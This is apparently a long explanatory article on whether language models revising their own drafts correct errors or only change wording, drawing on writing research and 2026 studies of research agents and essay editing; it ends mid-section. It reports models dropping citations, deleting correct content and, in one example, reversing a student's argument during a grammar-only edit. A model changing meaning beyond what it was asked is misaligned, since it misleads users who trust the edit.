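# Do language models revising their own drafts make substantive corrections or surface edits?

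## How writing researchers classify revisions, and how to apply the scheme to a model

In artificial intelligence, self-revision means that a language model edits or rewrites its own draft without new information from outside. Users request it when they ask a chatbot to improve its answer, and developers build it into products so that the model revises its text before a user sees it. The second draft nearly always differs from the first. The model may have corrected an error of fact or reasoning, or it may have changed only the wording and layout and left every error in place.

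Writing teachers worried about whether students were making substantive revisions well before anyone had the same worry about software. From about 1980, researchers in the United States developed ways to classify the changes between two drafts. They mainly distinguished changes to a text's content from changes to its surface, and this distinction also works for models if applied with some care.

A small example helps to fix the terms. Suppose that a model, asked how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, produces this:

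> Sunlight takes about 3 minutes to reach the Earth. The Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away, and light travels about 300,000 kilometres every second. An observer on Earth therefore sees the Sun as it was a short time ago.

The time given in the draft is wrong. Dividing 150 million by 300,000 gives 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. The other two figures are correct, so a reviser could find the mistake from the draft alone and fix it with a single keystroke.

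A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that developers fit to an enormous body of text so that it predicts what comes next. It answers a question by producing a word or part of a word, adding that to the text so far, and repeating. This procedure doesn't change earlier text, so a later sentence can contradict an earlier one but can't remove it. Many recent models write out long working before they answer, where they can try an idea and drop it. But to change an answer that has already appeared, a model needs a second pass.

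Preference training comes after that first fitting, which leaves a model able to continue almost any text but with no particular tendency to give useful answers. Developers show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices as a score, then adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. In some versions another model replaces the human judges. The training favours whatever the judge notices and likes, and a judge in a hurry will notice a tidy layout sooner than a wrong number. This gives us reason to suspect that preference training teaches polish, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

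In self-revision, the model receives its own draft with an instruction such as "check this and improve it" and writes a new version using only the draft and what it learned in training. In guided revision, someone or something else also tells the model what is wrong or what to change, for example through an editor's note or the error message from a program that failed to run. Results from guided revision often look much better, and they are easily mistaken for results of self-revision. The sunlight draft is a fair test of self-revision because the model needs no outside feedback to revise it.

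### Counting changes

American writing courses treated revision as copy-editing for most of the twentieth century, according to a survey of the research by Guislain (1988), in *Revision*. In a 1979 questionnaire, about 70% of 248 first-year university students said their earlier teachers had seldom or never required revision beyond correcting errors. The first attempts to classify changes were rough. A 1977 national assessment of schoolchildren used nine categories, ranging from neater handwriting to a complete change of approach, but Guislain complains that they overlapped, left gaps and followed no single criterion.

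Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, classified revisions by operation and level. The four operations were deletion, substitution, addition and reordering. The four levels were the word, the phrase, the sentence and the theme, by which she meant the extended statement of one idea. She compared twenty first-year students at Boston University and the University of Oklahoma with twenty journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays (one expressive, one explanatory and one persuasive) and rewrote each twice, producing nine texts. Sommers interviewed every writer after the final version of each essay.

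The students mostly swapped words. They used a thesaurus and worried about repeating words, but didn't notice when they repeated a point. They hardly ever added or moved material. When Sommers asked why they had not changed more, they told her in effect that they knew "something larger was wrong" but did not think moving words around would help. The experienced writers mostly changed sentences, largely by adding and deleting, but they used all four operations and worked at every level. They revised in cycles, looking mainly for the shape of the argument early on and attending to style later.

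But nobody rated the essays. Guislain notes that Sommers assumed the experienced writers' revisions gave better results, and thinks the assumption is probably safe. That may be true for essays, but the assumption is much less safe for facts. One of the experienced writers, working on a piece about the energy crisis, replaced public examples with private ones because they would be less controversial and so more persuasive. This is real revision, of a kind the students never attempted, but it has no bearing on whether anything in the essay was true.

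The grid has another weakness that matters for models. It records the size of the unit that changed but not whether the meaning changed. In the sunlight draft, replacing "3" with "8" and replacing "about" with "roughly" both count as word-level substitutions, though only the first changes the meaning.

Lillian Bridwell, also in 1980, supplied the missing ratings. According to Guislain, she gave a hundred pupils in their last year of high school one class period to describe a place and a second to revise the description. Independent raters scored both drafts for quality and sorted the changes by level. The second drafts were longer and better. Surface and word-level changes made up 57% of the changes, and pupils made more high-level changes when they had more time. But one of the least revised papers scored high, and the most heavily revised papers ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

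Earlier work tended to assume that more revision meant better revision. In 1976, Richard Beach sorted 26 undergraduates into extensive revisers and non-revisers and compared how they talked about their drafts, but he did not determine whose drafts improved. Bridwell's result makes that assumption hard to defend, but it does not show that heavy revision is useless. A pupil with a poor first draft has more to change, and the paper may improve a lot and still be rated near the bottom of the scale. To tell whether heavy revision failed to help or the heavily revised papers simply started out worse, one has to compare each paper's gain in quality with how much it changed. Models need the same comparison, because neither a count of edits nor the quality of the final text is enough alone to show whether revision helped.

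### The Faigley and Witte tree

In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published what Williams (2018) calls the most widely used and adapted method for measuring revision quantitatively. It first sorts changes by whether they affect the information in the text, a distinction Sommers's grid leaves out. If a change adds new information, or removes old information so that a reader could no longer infer it, Faigley and Witte call it a text-base change (more plainly, a meaning change). All other changes are surface changes. Both categories are divided further.

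| Branch | Kind | What it covers | Example from the sunlight draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface change | Formal | Spelling; tense, number and modality; abbreviation; punctuation; format | "kilometres" becomes "km" |
| Surface change | Meaning-preserving | Paraphrase | "roughly" becomes "approximately" |
| Meaning change | Microstructure | Content altered, gist the same | A new clause mentions that the distance varies over the year |
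| Meaning change | Macrostructure | Gist altered | "3 minutes" becomes "8 minutes" |

For every kind of change except formal ones, coders also record one of six operations. Additions, deletions and substitutions also appear in Sommers's scheme. Permutations are rearrangements. A distribution spreads material from one unit of text over several, as when a writer splits one long sentence into three, and a consolidation combines material from several units into one.

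A change belongs to macrostructure rather than microstructure if it would alter a summary of the text. Because summarizing every draft is slow, Faigley and Witte offered a quicker check: does the change affect how a reader understands other parts of the text? Neither test depends on the size of the change. In the sunlight draft, changing "3" to "8" is a macrostructure change because even a one-line summary would have to include the figure, though someone skimming for typing errors might classify it as a formal change.

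Faigley and Witte tried the scheme on three groups of six: inexperienced student writers, advanced students and expert adults. In Guislain's account, the inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students. When the experts revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more macrostructure changes than the students had. With only six people in each group, these results show tendencies, and the exact proportions may not be reliable.

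The experts may have changed less because they had already revised in their heads. Witte later argued that writers also revise a "pre-text", the sentences and plans they hold in mind before writing anything down, and that a writer who solves a problem there doesn't need to solve it on the page. Something similar may happen in a model that writes out working before it answers. If it tries three minutes in its working, does the division and changes the figure to eight, its first visible draft already includes the correction, so a comparison of visible drafts would miss it.

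Faigley and Witte were also careful not to overgeneralize from their counts. They wrote that the number and kind of changes depend on the reason for writing, the genre, the length of the task, and how well the writer knows the subject and the audience. They suggested that writing skill is partly the ability to respond to these factors. A profile of the changes a model makes to essays should therefore not be treated as a profile of the changes it makes to proofs or medical advice.

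Computational linguists have since built collections of annotated drafts that use the same split between surface and content revisions. ArgRewrite contains successive drafts of argumentative student essays, which researchers have also given to language models to edit. Its annotators further divide content revisions by the part a passage plays in the argument (claim, reasoning, evidence, or rebuttal). These labels distinguish a change of evidence from a change of reasoning, which the two-way split groups together. Re3 covers revisions of scientific papers. Its annotators separately record what an edit does (adding, deleting, or modifying) and its purpose, such as grammar, clarity, claim, and fact or evidence.

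Both schemes make it easier to tell which part of a document changed. But an annotator who labels an edit "evidence" records only that the evidence changed, so someone still has to check whether the new evidence is better than the old.

### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

A tree of changes shows how two drafts differ, but not how the writer got from one to the other. In 1987, John Hayes, Linda Flower and three colleagues described that process, drawing on sessions in which people revised texts while thinking aloud.

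Their model starts with task definition, the writer's usually unspoken idea of what revising involves. This idea determines which problems the writer will look for. Next comes evaluation, in which the writer reads the text for those problems. In detection, the writer senses that something is wrong. In diagnosis, the writer identifies it as a familiar kind of problem, such as "this figure contradicts that one". The writer then picks a strategy, which may be to ignore the problem, put it off, search for more information, rewrite or revise.

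Here, rewriting means writing the passage again from scratch, which a writer can do with only a vague feeling that it is no good. Revising, in the narrow sense, means diagnosing the problem and changing the faulty part to fix it. Roussey, Piolat and Guercin (1990), in *Revising Strategies for Different Text Types*, likewise say that the choice between the two depends on how well the reviser has defined the problem.

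Hayes and his colleagues also listed the kinds of reading that evaluation draws on and the problems each exposes. Readers find spelling errors by decoding the words and grammatical errors by using their knowledge of grammar. They find faulty logic and inconsistencies by drawing inferences from the stated facts, and factual errors by using their knowledge of the world. The sunlight draft has no spelling or grammatical errors, but a reviser could catch its wrong figure either by doing the division or by remembering that the answer is about eight minutes.

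How students revise depends heavily on how they understand the task. In *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, Wallace and Hayes (1991) asked two groups of first-year students to revise the same text. They told one group only to make it better, and first gave the other eight minutes of instruction in revising globally, meaning across the whole text. The instructed students made significantly more global changes, and judges rated their texts significantly higher. Eight minutes is too short to teach anyone to write, so these students probably already knew how to revise at depth but hadn't realized they were expected to.

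This finding makes model revisions harder to interpret, because a prompt such as "improve this draft" gives about as much guidance as the uninstructed group received. If a model responds with a paraphrase, it may be unable to find the error, or it may have treated "improve" mainly as a request to change the style. A careful experimenter tries more than one wording before concluding that a model cannot do better.

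Writers can also detect a problem without being able to diagnose it. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had ninety children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades (roughly nine to fourteen years old) stop after each sentence, choose one of eleven ready-made evaluations, give a reason for it, and then choose one of six remedies. Guislain reports that the children mostly chose sensible evaluations, but that only the eighth-graders, on average, gave sound reasons for them. Becker reports in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* that 74% of the children in one such study thought the routine made writing easier, although their revisions usually did not improve the text.

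Writers also sometimes remove errors they haven't noticed. In 1986 Flower, Hayes and others gave students, teachers and professional writers a letter about college sport from one coach to another, in which the researchers had planted problems, and asked them to turn it into a handout for new students. According to Becker, the experts detected 58% of the planted problems, but 91% were gone from their finished handouts. Flower and her colleagues explained the gap by two rules that experts seem to follow. They stop looking for small problems once they find a large one, and if they find a great many problems, they rewrite the text instead of continuing to list them. The students detected fewer of the planted problems and introduced new ones when they rewrote.

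Rewriting a draft for a first-year student instead of a colleague will probably remove phrases that would baffle the student, but we shouldn't count on it to correct wrong facts. If the new draft includes a figure, the rewriter copies it from the old one, even if it's wrong.

Roussey and colleagues used texts whose correct form they knew in advance, as most tests of models also do. Forty-eight ten-year-olds and forty-eight adults corrected short texts about dolphins by moving pieces of text on a screen. Each text contained three errors inside statements and three in the order or selection of statements. The researchers measured how far each result was from the correct version. All the texts began at a distance of 0.50, and 47 adults and 41 children reduced it. The more expert adults reached 0.10 and the less expert adults between 0.32 and 0.36, but the less expert children reached only 0.43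 or 0.44, so some participants improved the text while correcting little of what was wrong with it.

They also found that the Hayes and Flower model, which describes every correction as a fresh run through the same sequence, doesn't account for the difficulty of making several corrections that have to fit together. A local repair can require changes in distant parts of the draft. In the sunlight draft, nothing else depends on the digit, so changing it is enough. If the draft had gone on to compare the journey with the length of a pop song, correcting the digit would have meant removing that comparison too.

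### Depth is not correctness

Writing researchers had good reason to want students to revise more deeply, since their students were swapping synonyms. Applying the same preference to models can mislead, because the depth of a revision measures how much the meaning changed, not whether it became more accurate. Four possible revisions of the sunlight draft show how far depth and accuracy can diverge.

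The first reviser changes "3" to "8" and touches nothing else.

The second produces this:

> Light from the Sun takes around three minutes to reach Earth. The Sun is some 150 million kilometres away, and light travels approximately 300,000 kilometres each second. Anyone looking at the Sun therefore sees it as it was slightly earlier.

The third reviser notices that the distance and the travel time disagree, but changes the distance, which was correct. Light travels 54 million kilometres in three minutes, so the reviser replaces "roughly 150 million kilometres" with "roughly 54 million kilometres". The fourth is uneasy about the opening sentence and deletes it.

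| Revision | Extent | Depth | Effect on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" becomes "8" | One character | Macrostructure | False figure becomes true |
| Full paraphrase | Nearly every sentence recast | Surface, meaning-preserving | Error stays |
| "150" becomes "54" | One number | Microstructure | True figure becomes false; the first error stays |
| Opening sentence deleted | One sentence | Macrostructure | False claim gone; the answer is gone with it |

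Only the first is a substantive correction, a change in meaning that replaces something false or invalid with something true or valid, or adds something that was missing. The second is the case people fear from models, where the text looks thoroughly reworked but still contains the same mistake in new wording.

The third is worse. The reviser found a real inconsistency and did the arithmetic correctly, but changed the correct figure to match the wrong one. A reader who checks the division in the new draft will find no problem, whereas the same check would have exposed the inconsistency in the original.

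How to score the fourth revision depends on what is counted. It reduces the number of false statements from one to none, but it leaves the question about sunlight unanswered. Human writers can also cut good material. Guislain cites a case study of a student who left out important detail for fear of boring the reader. Any measure that rewards a model for having few false statements will also reward it for cutting text, so a fair measure has to record what the model removed.

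The two axes are not fully independent. A surface change by definition neither adds nor removes information, so it cannot make a false statement true. (Moving a decimal point looks like a punctuation edit, but it alters the information and therefore counts as a meaning change.) Every substantive correction is thus a meaning change, and a revision cannot contain more corrections than meaning changes. But a large number of meaning changes does not show that a revision made many corrections, since those changes may have introduced new mistakes instead.

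### When a second pass raises accuracy

For tasks with a right answer, the effect of revision on truth comes down to a short piece of bookkeeping. Let p be the share of first drafts that are right. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right, and b the breakage rate, the share of right answers that a revision makes wrong or drops. Revision adds (1 − p)r to the right answers and takes away pb. The change in accuracy is therefore

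(1 − p)r − pb

and revision helps only when r is greater than pb / (1 − p).

If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly on the first try (p = 0.80) and revising breaks 5% of its right answers, it loses 40. It must then correct 40 of its 200 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 0.20, just to keep the same score. A stronger model that gets 950 right and has a breakage rate of only 2% loses 19 answers. But it has only 50 wrong answers, so it must correct more than 19 of them, a recovery rate above 0.38, before revision improves its score.

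The stronger model revises more carefully than the weaker one but still faces a higher bar. The condition is equivalent to r/b > p / (1 − p), and the right-hand side is 4 at 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The errors left in a very good first draft are also likely to be the hard ones, and nothing has changed between drafts to remove what caused them. The same instruction to revise could therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one.

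The net change in accuracy can also hide many changes to individual answers. Suppose a model revises 1,000 answers, of which 80% are right (p = 0.80). If it corrects 10% of the wrong answers and breaks none of the right ones, it fixes 20 answers. If it corrects half the wrong answers and breaks 10% of the right ones, it fixes 100 and breaks 80. Accuracy rises by two percentage points in both cases, so a table that lists only accuracy before and after revision can't distinguish them, though the difference matters a lot to someone who depends on a particular answer.

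The distinction between detection and repair fits inside the recovery rate. Call d the share of errors that the reviser notices, s the share of those that it then repairs, and u the share of unnoticed errors that vanish anyway in the course of rewriting. Then

r = ds + (1 − d)u

The experts with the coach's letter had d = 0.58 and r = 0.91. Even if they repaired every problem they noticed, u, the share of missed problems that rewriting removed anyway, must have been at least 0.33 / 0.42, or about 0.79. For a wrong figure, u is presumably much nearer zero, so correcting it depends almost entirely on noticing the error and knowing what to put in its place. A model that fails at either will rarely correct the figure, however much it rewrites.

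The formula works best for short answers. A long document contains many claims, so the unit of analysis has to be the passage or the single claim. The second draft may also contain claims that the first did not, and neither r nor b covers these. The formula would have given too high a score to the students who introduced new problems into the coach's letter, so new errors in long texts need a separate count.

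### Coding a model's revisions

To apply the two axes to a model's work, a coder first lines up the two drafts and marks each difference, then assigns each difference a depth from the Faigley and Witte tree, and finally checks the affected claims against a source or a calculation. The last step takes the most work, and the summary test doesn't reduce that work.

The first step is harder with a chat model than with a person revising in pencil, who leaves most of the page alone. A model asked to improve a draft typically prints the whole text again, even if it alters only one word. Researchers therefore have to compare the drafts, or read any working the model wrote out, to tell whether it altered a part it had identified as faulty or produced a new text that happens to resemble the old one. If the second draft follows a new plan, there may be no sensible way to pair its sentences with those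 of the first, and counts of additions and deletions are then of little use.

Experiments on language models usually measure something other than the depth of a revision. Some report accuracy before and after revision, including experiments in which people and models review their answers in the same way. Others report the number of words changed, a score from a human or automatic judge, or what happened to errors that the experimenters planted. Readers have to infer depth from these measures, and some are better suited to this than others. Planted errors come closest to measuring depth, because the experimenter knows exactly which change in meaning would count as a correction. The number of words changed is the least reliable, because by that measure the full paraphrase of the sunlight draft is a major revision and the correction of "3" to "8" is a tiny one.

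## Research agents told to reflect on their reports and revise them

A deep research agent is a program that uses one or more language models to research a question on the web and write a report of a few thousand words with links to its sources. A user may well ask for a second draft before relying on the report.

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how five research agents revise their own reports. In one condition, the only instruction was "Please reflect on your current report and revise it," with no indication of what was wrong. The agents could search the web again, so this is slightly looser than strict self-revision, but searching should, if anything, make the task easier.

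### Five agents and four scores

OpenAI and Perplexity sell two of the agents and disclose little about how they work. The OpenAI agent was the cheaper version, built on o4-mini. LangChain's Open Deep Research has public code, and the researchers ran it mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The other two, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu, have public code and public models that their developers trained for this kind of work.

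The agents answered 266 questions from three existing collections: 101 from ResearchRubrics, 100 from Dr. Bench and 65 from ResearcherBench, which covers artificial intelligence. For each question, experts had written a checklist of what a good report should contain. The checklists average 13 to 26 items, depending on the collection.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, Mr Dre, gives each report four scores. For coverage, another language model, the judge, marks each checklist item as present (1), partly present (0.5) or absent (0), and the score is the weighted average. A few items carry negative weights because they describe things a report should avoid, such as a common misconception.

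Two scores measure how well sources support a report's claims. A model splits the report into single factual claims, and a judge compares each linked claim with the page it links to. Citation faithfulness is the share of linked claims that the linked pages support. Claim groundedness is the share of all claims in the report that are supported this way. If a report makes 60 claims, links 30 of them, and the linked pages support 20, its faithfulness is 67% and its groundedness is 33%.

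The presentation score is the share of ten yes-or-no checks that a report passes, covering matters such as section order, consistent headings and the use of lists.

Chen and colleagues also compute a break rate, which is the share of checklist items covered at least partly by the earlier report that score lower in the revision. This is close to the breakage rate defined earlier, but it also counts drops from full to partial coverage, and it measures whether the report includes the content rather than whether the report is correct.

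### What the bare instruction did

The table gives the percentage-point change from the first report to the second, after the instruction to reflect. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result on the three question collections. The break rate is an average.

| Agent | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness | Presentation | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −3.9 to −0.8 | −10.3 to −2.4 | −8.4 to −4.4 | +0.7 to +2.9 | 14.9% |
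| Perplexity | −7.3 to −5.2 | −67.4 to −55.6 | −59.1 to −48.1 | +2.5 to +6.0 | 20.5% |
| LangChain | +3.2 to +3.8 | −8.5 to −3.3 | −10.4 to −1.0 | −0.2 to 0.0 | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | −0.7 to +0.2 | not scored | not scored | −1.2 to +0.2 | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | −0.7 to −0.1 | −5.7 to −2.6 | −3.5 to +0.3 | −1.9 to −1.1 | 11.4% |

The OpenAI and Perplexity agents' second reports were better presented on all three collections and worse on everything else, as a sceptic about self-revision would predict. Perplexity's faithfulness fell from 72–76% to 8–16%.

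LangChain's agent is the exception on coverage, with a gain of about 3.6 points. Tongyi's and DR Tulu's scores for coverage and presentation barely changed (Tongyi's developers didn't train it to cite, so it has no citation scores). Their break rates show that both agents did change their reports. About a tenth of what they had covered got worse, so the revisions must have added roughly as much coverage as they lost, the kind of cancellation that can occur in the accuracy formula.

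Chen and colleagues report that coverage fell under every kind of instruction. With the bare instruction to reflect, however, the drop was statistically significant in their tests only for OpenAI and Perplexity. The small declines for Tongyi and DR Tulu could be due to chance.

### Where the citations went

Missing links can explain only part of Perplexity's collapse, because the links that remained were also worse. After the instruction to reflect, 68% of its reports contained no citations, and the average report went from about 126 linked claims to 25. Linked pages had supported 96 of those 126 claims, or about 77%, but they supported only about 9 of the remaining 25.

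These scores show that a reader could check far less of Perplexity's second reports, but not that those reports contained more errors, since removing a claim's link doesn't make the claim false. Deleting a link is still a meaning change on the Faigley and Witte tree, even if it looks like tidying, because the reader can no longer tell where the claim came from.

After revision, the reports by OpenAI's agent made nearly as many claims as before, but fewer of them were supported. On average, the number of claims per report fell from 64 to 62, the number with links from 29 to 24, and the number with support from about 21 to 16.

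With LangChain's agent, the problem came from adding material. Its second reports made almost 11 more claims on average, but the number of supported claims rose by fewer than 2. The new content earns credit on the checklist, and some of it was presumably what the experts wanted, but most of it had no source to support it.

All five agents changed the substance of their reports by dropping content, adding claims or cutting the connection between claims and sources, so the complaint that models only polish their drafts doesn't fit these results well. The revisions mostly didn't help. The scores don't separate microstructure from macrostructure changes, because a lost checklist item might be a passing detail or the main finding.

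Chen and colleagues say it is not yet fully understood why the citations got worse. An agent might, for instance, rewrite from its old report without searching again and lose track of its sources. Chen and colleagues counted links and claims but not searches, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

### Telling the agent what to change

The same agents did much better at following specific requests. In the content condition, the researchers picked one checklist item that the first report had missed and had a model write a casual user comment asking for it. The agents made 90% to 94% of the requested changes. In the format condition, the comment asked only for a change of layout or style, such as a glossary or a summary at the top, and the agents complied 93% of the time on average.

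They also damaged a lot of content they hadn't been asked to change. The break rate averaged 31% after a content request and 21% after a format request, compared with 13% after the bare instruction to reflect. After content requests, the one repaired item couldn't make up for these losses, and every agent except DR Tulu ended with lower coverage than it started with. Coverage also fell for all five agents after format requests, by between 1 and 16 points, though a format change should not affect coverage.

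In one example printed by Chen and colleagues, the comment on a report about the data company Palantir asked only for more variety in sentence length. The revision was choppier, but it also dropped a paragraph about the company's move onto the stock market and its early revenue. The original had correctly said that Palantir went public through a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without a new offering, though it also used the term IPO. The revision kept only the incorrect term, IPO.

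Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit more aggressively when given a specific target, which would explain why they broke the least when given the vague instruction. But this doesn't fit well with another of their findings. When several missing items were put into one comment, the agents still fixed most of them, and the break rate went down.

More rounds of revision did not solve the problem. The longer runs used 75 questions on which every agent's first report had missed at least four items. Repeating the bare instruction to revise over four drafts lowered coverage, faithfulness and groundedness. Asking for a different missing item each round gradually raised coverage for OpenAI, LangChain and DR Tulu, but not for Perplexity or Tongyi. By the fourth draft, all five still scored well below what they would have reached by making every requested change without making the rest of the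 report worse. The gap was 9 points for OpenAI and 26 for Perplexity.

Later revisions undid some earlier repairs. Perplexity's agent had satisfied 90% of requests at the second draft, but its fourth draft satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far, even though the earlier comments were still in its input.

The researchers then tried two remedies on the OpenAI agent and DR Tulu. In the first, they used GPT-4.1 to turn the comment into a list of local edits, each tied to a short quotation from the report, and told the agent to change nothing else. In the second, they gave the report to a separate model, Qwen3-30B, which is good at following instructions and could make up to ten web searches.

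These remedies partly worked. After content requests, the separate reviser cut OpenAI's break rate from 30% to 11% and turned a coverage loss of 3.7 points into a gain of 5.1. For DR Tulu, the break rate fell from 26% to under 10%. But OpenAI's citation faithfulness fell by 30 points instead of 22, and neither remedy reduced break rates much after format requests. The researchers tested the remedies only with specific comments. Writing a list of local edits requires knowing which edits to make, and an agent told only to reflect has not been given that information.

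### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4.1-mini did all the judging, so some reported breaks might be cases where it failed to recognize reworded content. Two of the researchers reviewed its verdicts on 30 checklist items that it had marked as covered in the first report and broken in the revision. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts on first reports and 97% on revisions. This is good evidence that most reported breaks are real, but the sample came only from the conditions with specific comments, and the check couldn't detect breaks that the judge missed.

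The presentation scores deserve less trust. LangChain's and Tongyi's first reports already scored above 99%, which left almost no room for improvement. Perplexity's scored lowest, at about 90%, and gained the most. A little of that gain may come from how the reports were scored. One of the ten questions is whether cross-references, including citations in the text, are consistent, and the scorers leave it out if a report has none. A report that loses all its citations is therefore not scored on a question it might have failed.

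A more basic limit is that none of the four scores directly measures whether claims are true. If a report on the Sun said that light takes three minutes to reach Earth, with no link and no checklist item about it, correcting the figure to eight would not change any of the scores. Mr Dre is much better at detecting lost content than at detecting corrected errors.

The agents also ran on 2025 models that were not the strongest of that year. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's more capable o3-deep-research on ten questions, at an estimated five to eight dollars a report. When told to reflect, it broke only 4.6% of the items it had already covered, and its coverage and presentation hardly changed, but citation faithfulness still fell by 22 points. Ten questions are too few to estimate any of these figures precisely.

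### Later tests

A smaller follow-up, *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers some of these gaps. It tests the same one-line instruction on LangChain's agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 50 research tasks from the DRACO benchmark. More than half of DRACO's criteria test whether the report states particular facts correctly, so the benchmark comes closer to measuring substantive correction.

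For comparison, they also provided guidance on the agents' research. A model used the criteria a report had met and missed to identify where the research was insufficient, then wrote a comment on where to investigate further without revealing any answers.

| Model | Criteria gained / lost after reflection | Change in score | Criteria gained / lost after guidance | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
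| GPT-4.1-mini | 174 / 112 | +2.4 | 393 / 126 | +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 158 / 145 | +0.1 | 374 / 166 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 199 / 198 | −0.5 | 301 / 166 | +8.2 |

The losses are about the same size in both conditions. What guidance changed was the number of gains, which roughly doubled for the GPT models and rose by half for DeepSeek. The agents could find missing material and add it once they knew where to look, but on their own they seldom looked in the right place. (The guidance did come from the same criteria that produced the scores, so it pointed straight at what the benchmark rewards. An ordinary user's advice would probably help less.)

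Extra searching and writing didn't make up for the lack of direction. When told to reflect, DeepSeek's agent went from 23 web searches per report to 32, and its reports grew from about 5,800 words to 8,200. It met more of the criteria for breadth and depth of analysis, but it stopped meeting 123 factual criteria and started meeting only 105 others. GPT-4.1 also searched more, with almost no net gain. So skipped searches are not what limits self-revision, at least in LangChain's agent.

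After reflection, all three models scored lower on presentation. They also included more citations (over a third more in DeepSeek's case), so none had a collapse like Perplexity's. Revising toward better presentation and weaker sourcing therefore seems specific to particular agents rather than general to research agents.

The losses probably come largely from how the agent produces a second draft. LangChain's system writes a new report from scratch every time, even though Sabharwal and colleagues told it to keep everything that was still valid. In a further round of guided revision, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of the links from its previous report and less than 2% of its five-word sequences, and it no longer met 24% of the criteria it had met before. DeepSeek kept 54% of its links and 27% of its five-word sequences, and no longer met 9% of the criteria. Three models are too few to establish a rule,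 but the pattern makes sense because a writer who starts again has to get every correct figure right a second time. In one guided revision of a report on the exchange operator CME Group, the agent replaced a correct figure for quarterly net income with a wrong one and dropped a 500-million-dollar debt.

No one has published a comparable reflection test on the strongest agents of late 2026. The nearest evidence on frontier models comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which studied guided edits to human-written documents. The researchers asked 19 models to transform a document and then undo the transformation, for example by splitting an account ledger into separate files and merging them again. A perfect editor would return the original. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost or corrupted about a quarter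 of the content on average, though most models handled Python code almost without loss.

Those edits are heavier than most revisions, and each did little damage: the three models still scored between 94% and 97% after the first two. But the test shows that the research agents' losses can't simply be blamed on weak models. It also casts doubt on the obvious remedy of letting models change part of a document without reproducing the rest. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code so that they could do this, and the models' scores dropped by another 6 points on average. The tools were basic, though, and the models mostly used them to write whole files out again.

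## Models asked for light edits to human essays

Research agents lost content even when a user asked only for a new format. A model asked to polish a draft may change its content, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that models revising their own work only polish drafts that need correcting.

The best evidence on this comes from models editing essays that people wrote, so it is not strictly evidence about self-revision. It is still useful because the writers also revised the same essays themselves, which provides a baseline that tests on models' own drafts lack. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a model changed more than a careful human reviser would have.

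### Five instructions for 86 essays

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote a newspaper-style opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on the content and surface features of every draft, and the students then wrote second drafts. These essays make up the second version of ArgRewrite, the collection whose annotators label changes by claim, reasoning and evidence.

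In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. All three are small, cheap models, much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers gave each model five instructions, which they call general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion, and ran each instruction with and without the expert's comments.

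The "minimal" condition has a misleading name. The researchers describe it as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt they printed reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that follows this prompt will rewrite the whole essay. The researchers asked for a light edit only in the grammar condition, where they told the model to revise the essay for grammar.

### How far the essays moved

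To measure changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues used embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers. Developers train these models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list gives the coordinates of a point, and the distance between the points for two drafts indicates how much the essay's meaning changed. To plot the points, the researchers reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most.

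The table gives average shifts measured with the embedding model MiniLM. Cells with two figures show results from the runs with and without the expert's comments.

| Name in the study | What the prompt asked for | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise for grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Minimal | Rewrite at a similar length | 0.312 and 0.347 | 0.294 and 0.240 |
| Expansion | Develop the ideas in more detail | 0.354 | 0.383 and 0.361 |

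Grammar edits moved the essays between a ninth and a fifth as far as the "minimal" rewrites did. Those rewrites moved the essays nearly as far as expansion did, and slightly further with Claude Haiku (0.225 against 0.199, both with comments). This is unsurprising given the prompt's wording, and it is weak evidence of whether these models can make minimal edits when actually asked to.

In the plots, the students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. All three models moved the essays in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays.

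Grammar edits moved the essays about three times as far with the expert's comments as without them, as measured by a second embedding model. Without comments, the shift was 0.010 to 0.013. With comments, it was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. These distances are not comparable with MiniLM's. Abdulhai and colleagues stress that models altered the meaning even with expert feedback and an instruction to fix only the grammar. But the expert's comments might have asked for other changes, such as stronger evidence, which would conflict with that instruction. The extra movement may show that the models ignored the instruction, or that they followed the expert's comments.

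### A grammar edit that reversed a reason

The paper's most convincing evidence is a single example. One student ended by arguing that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When given the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

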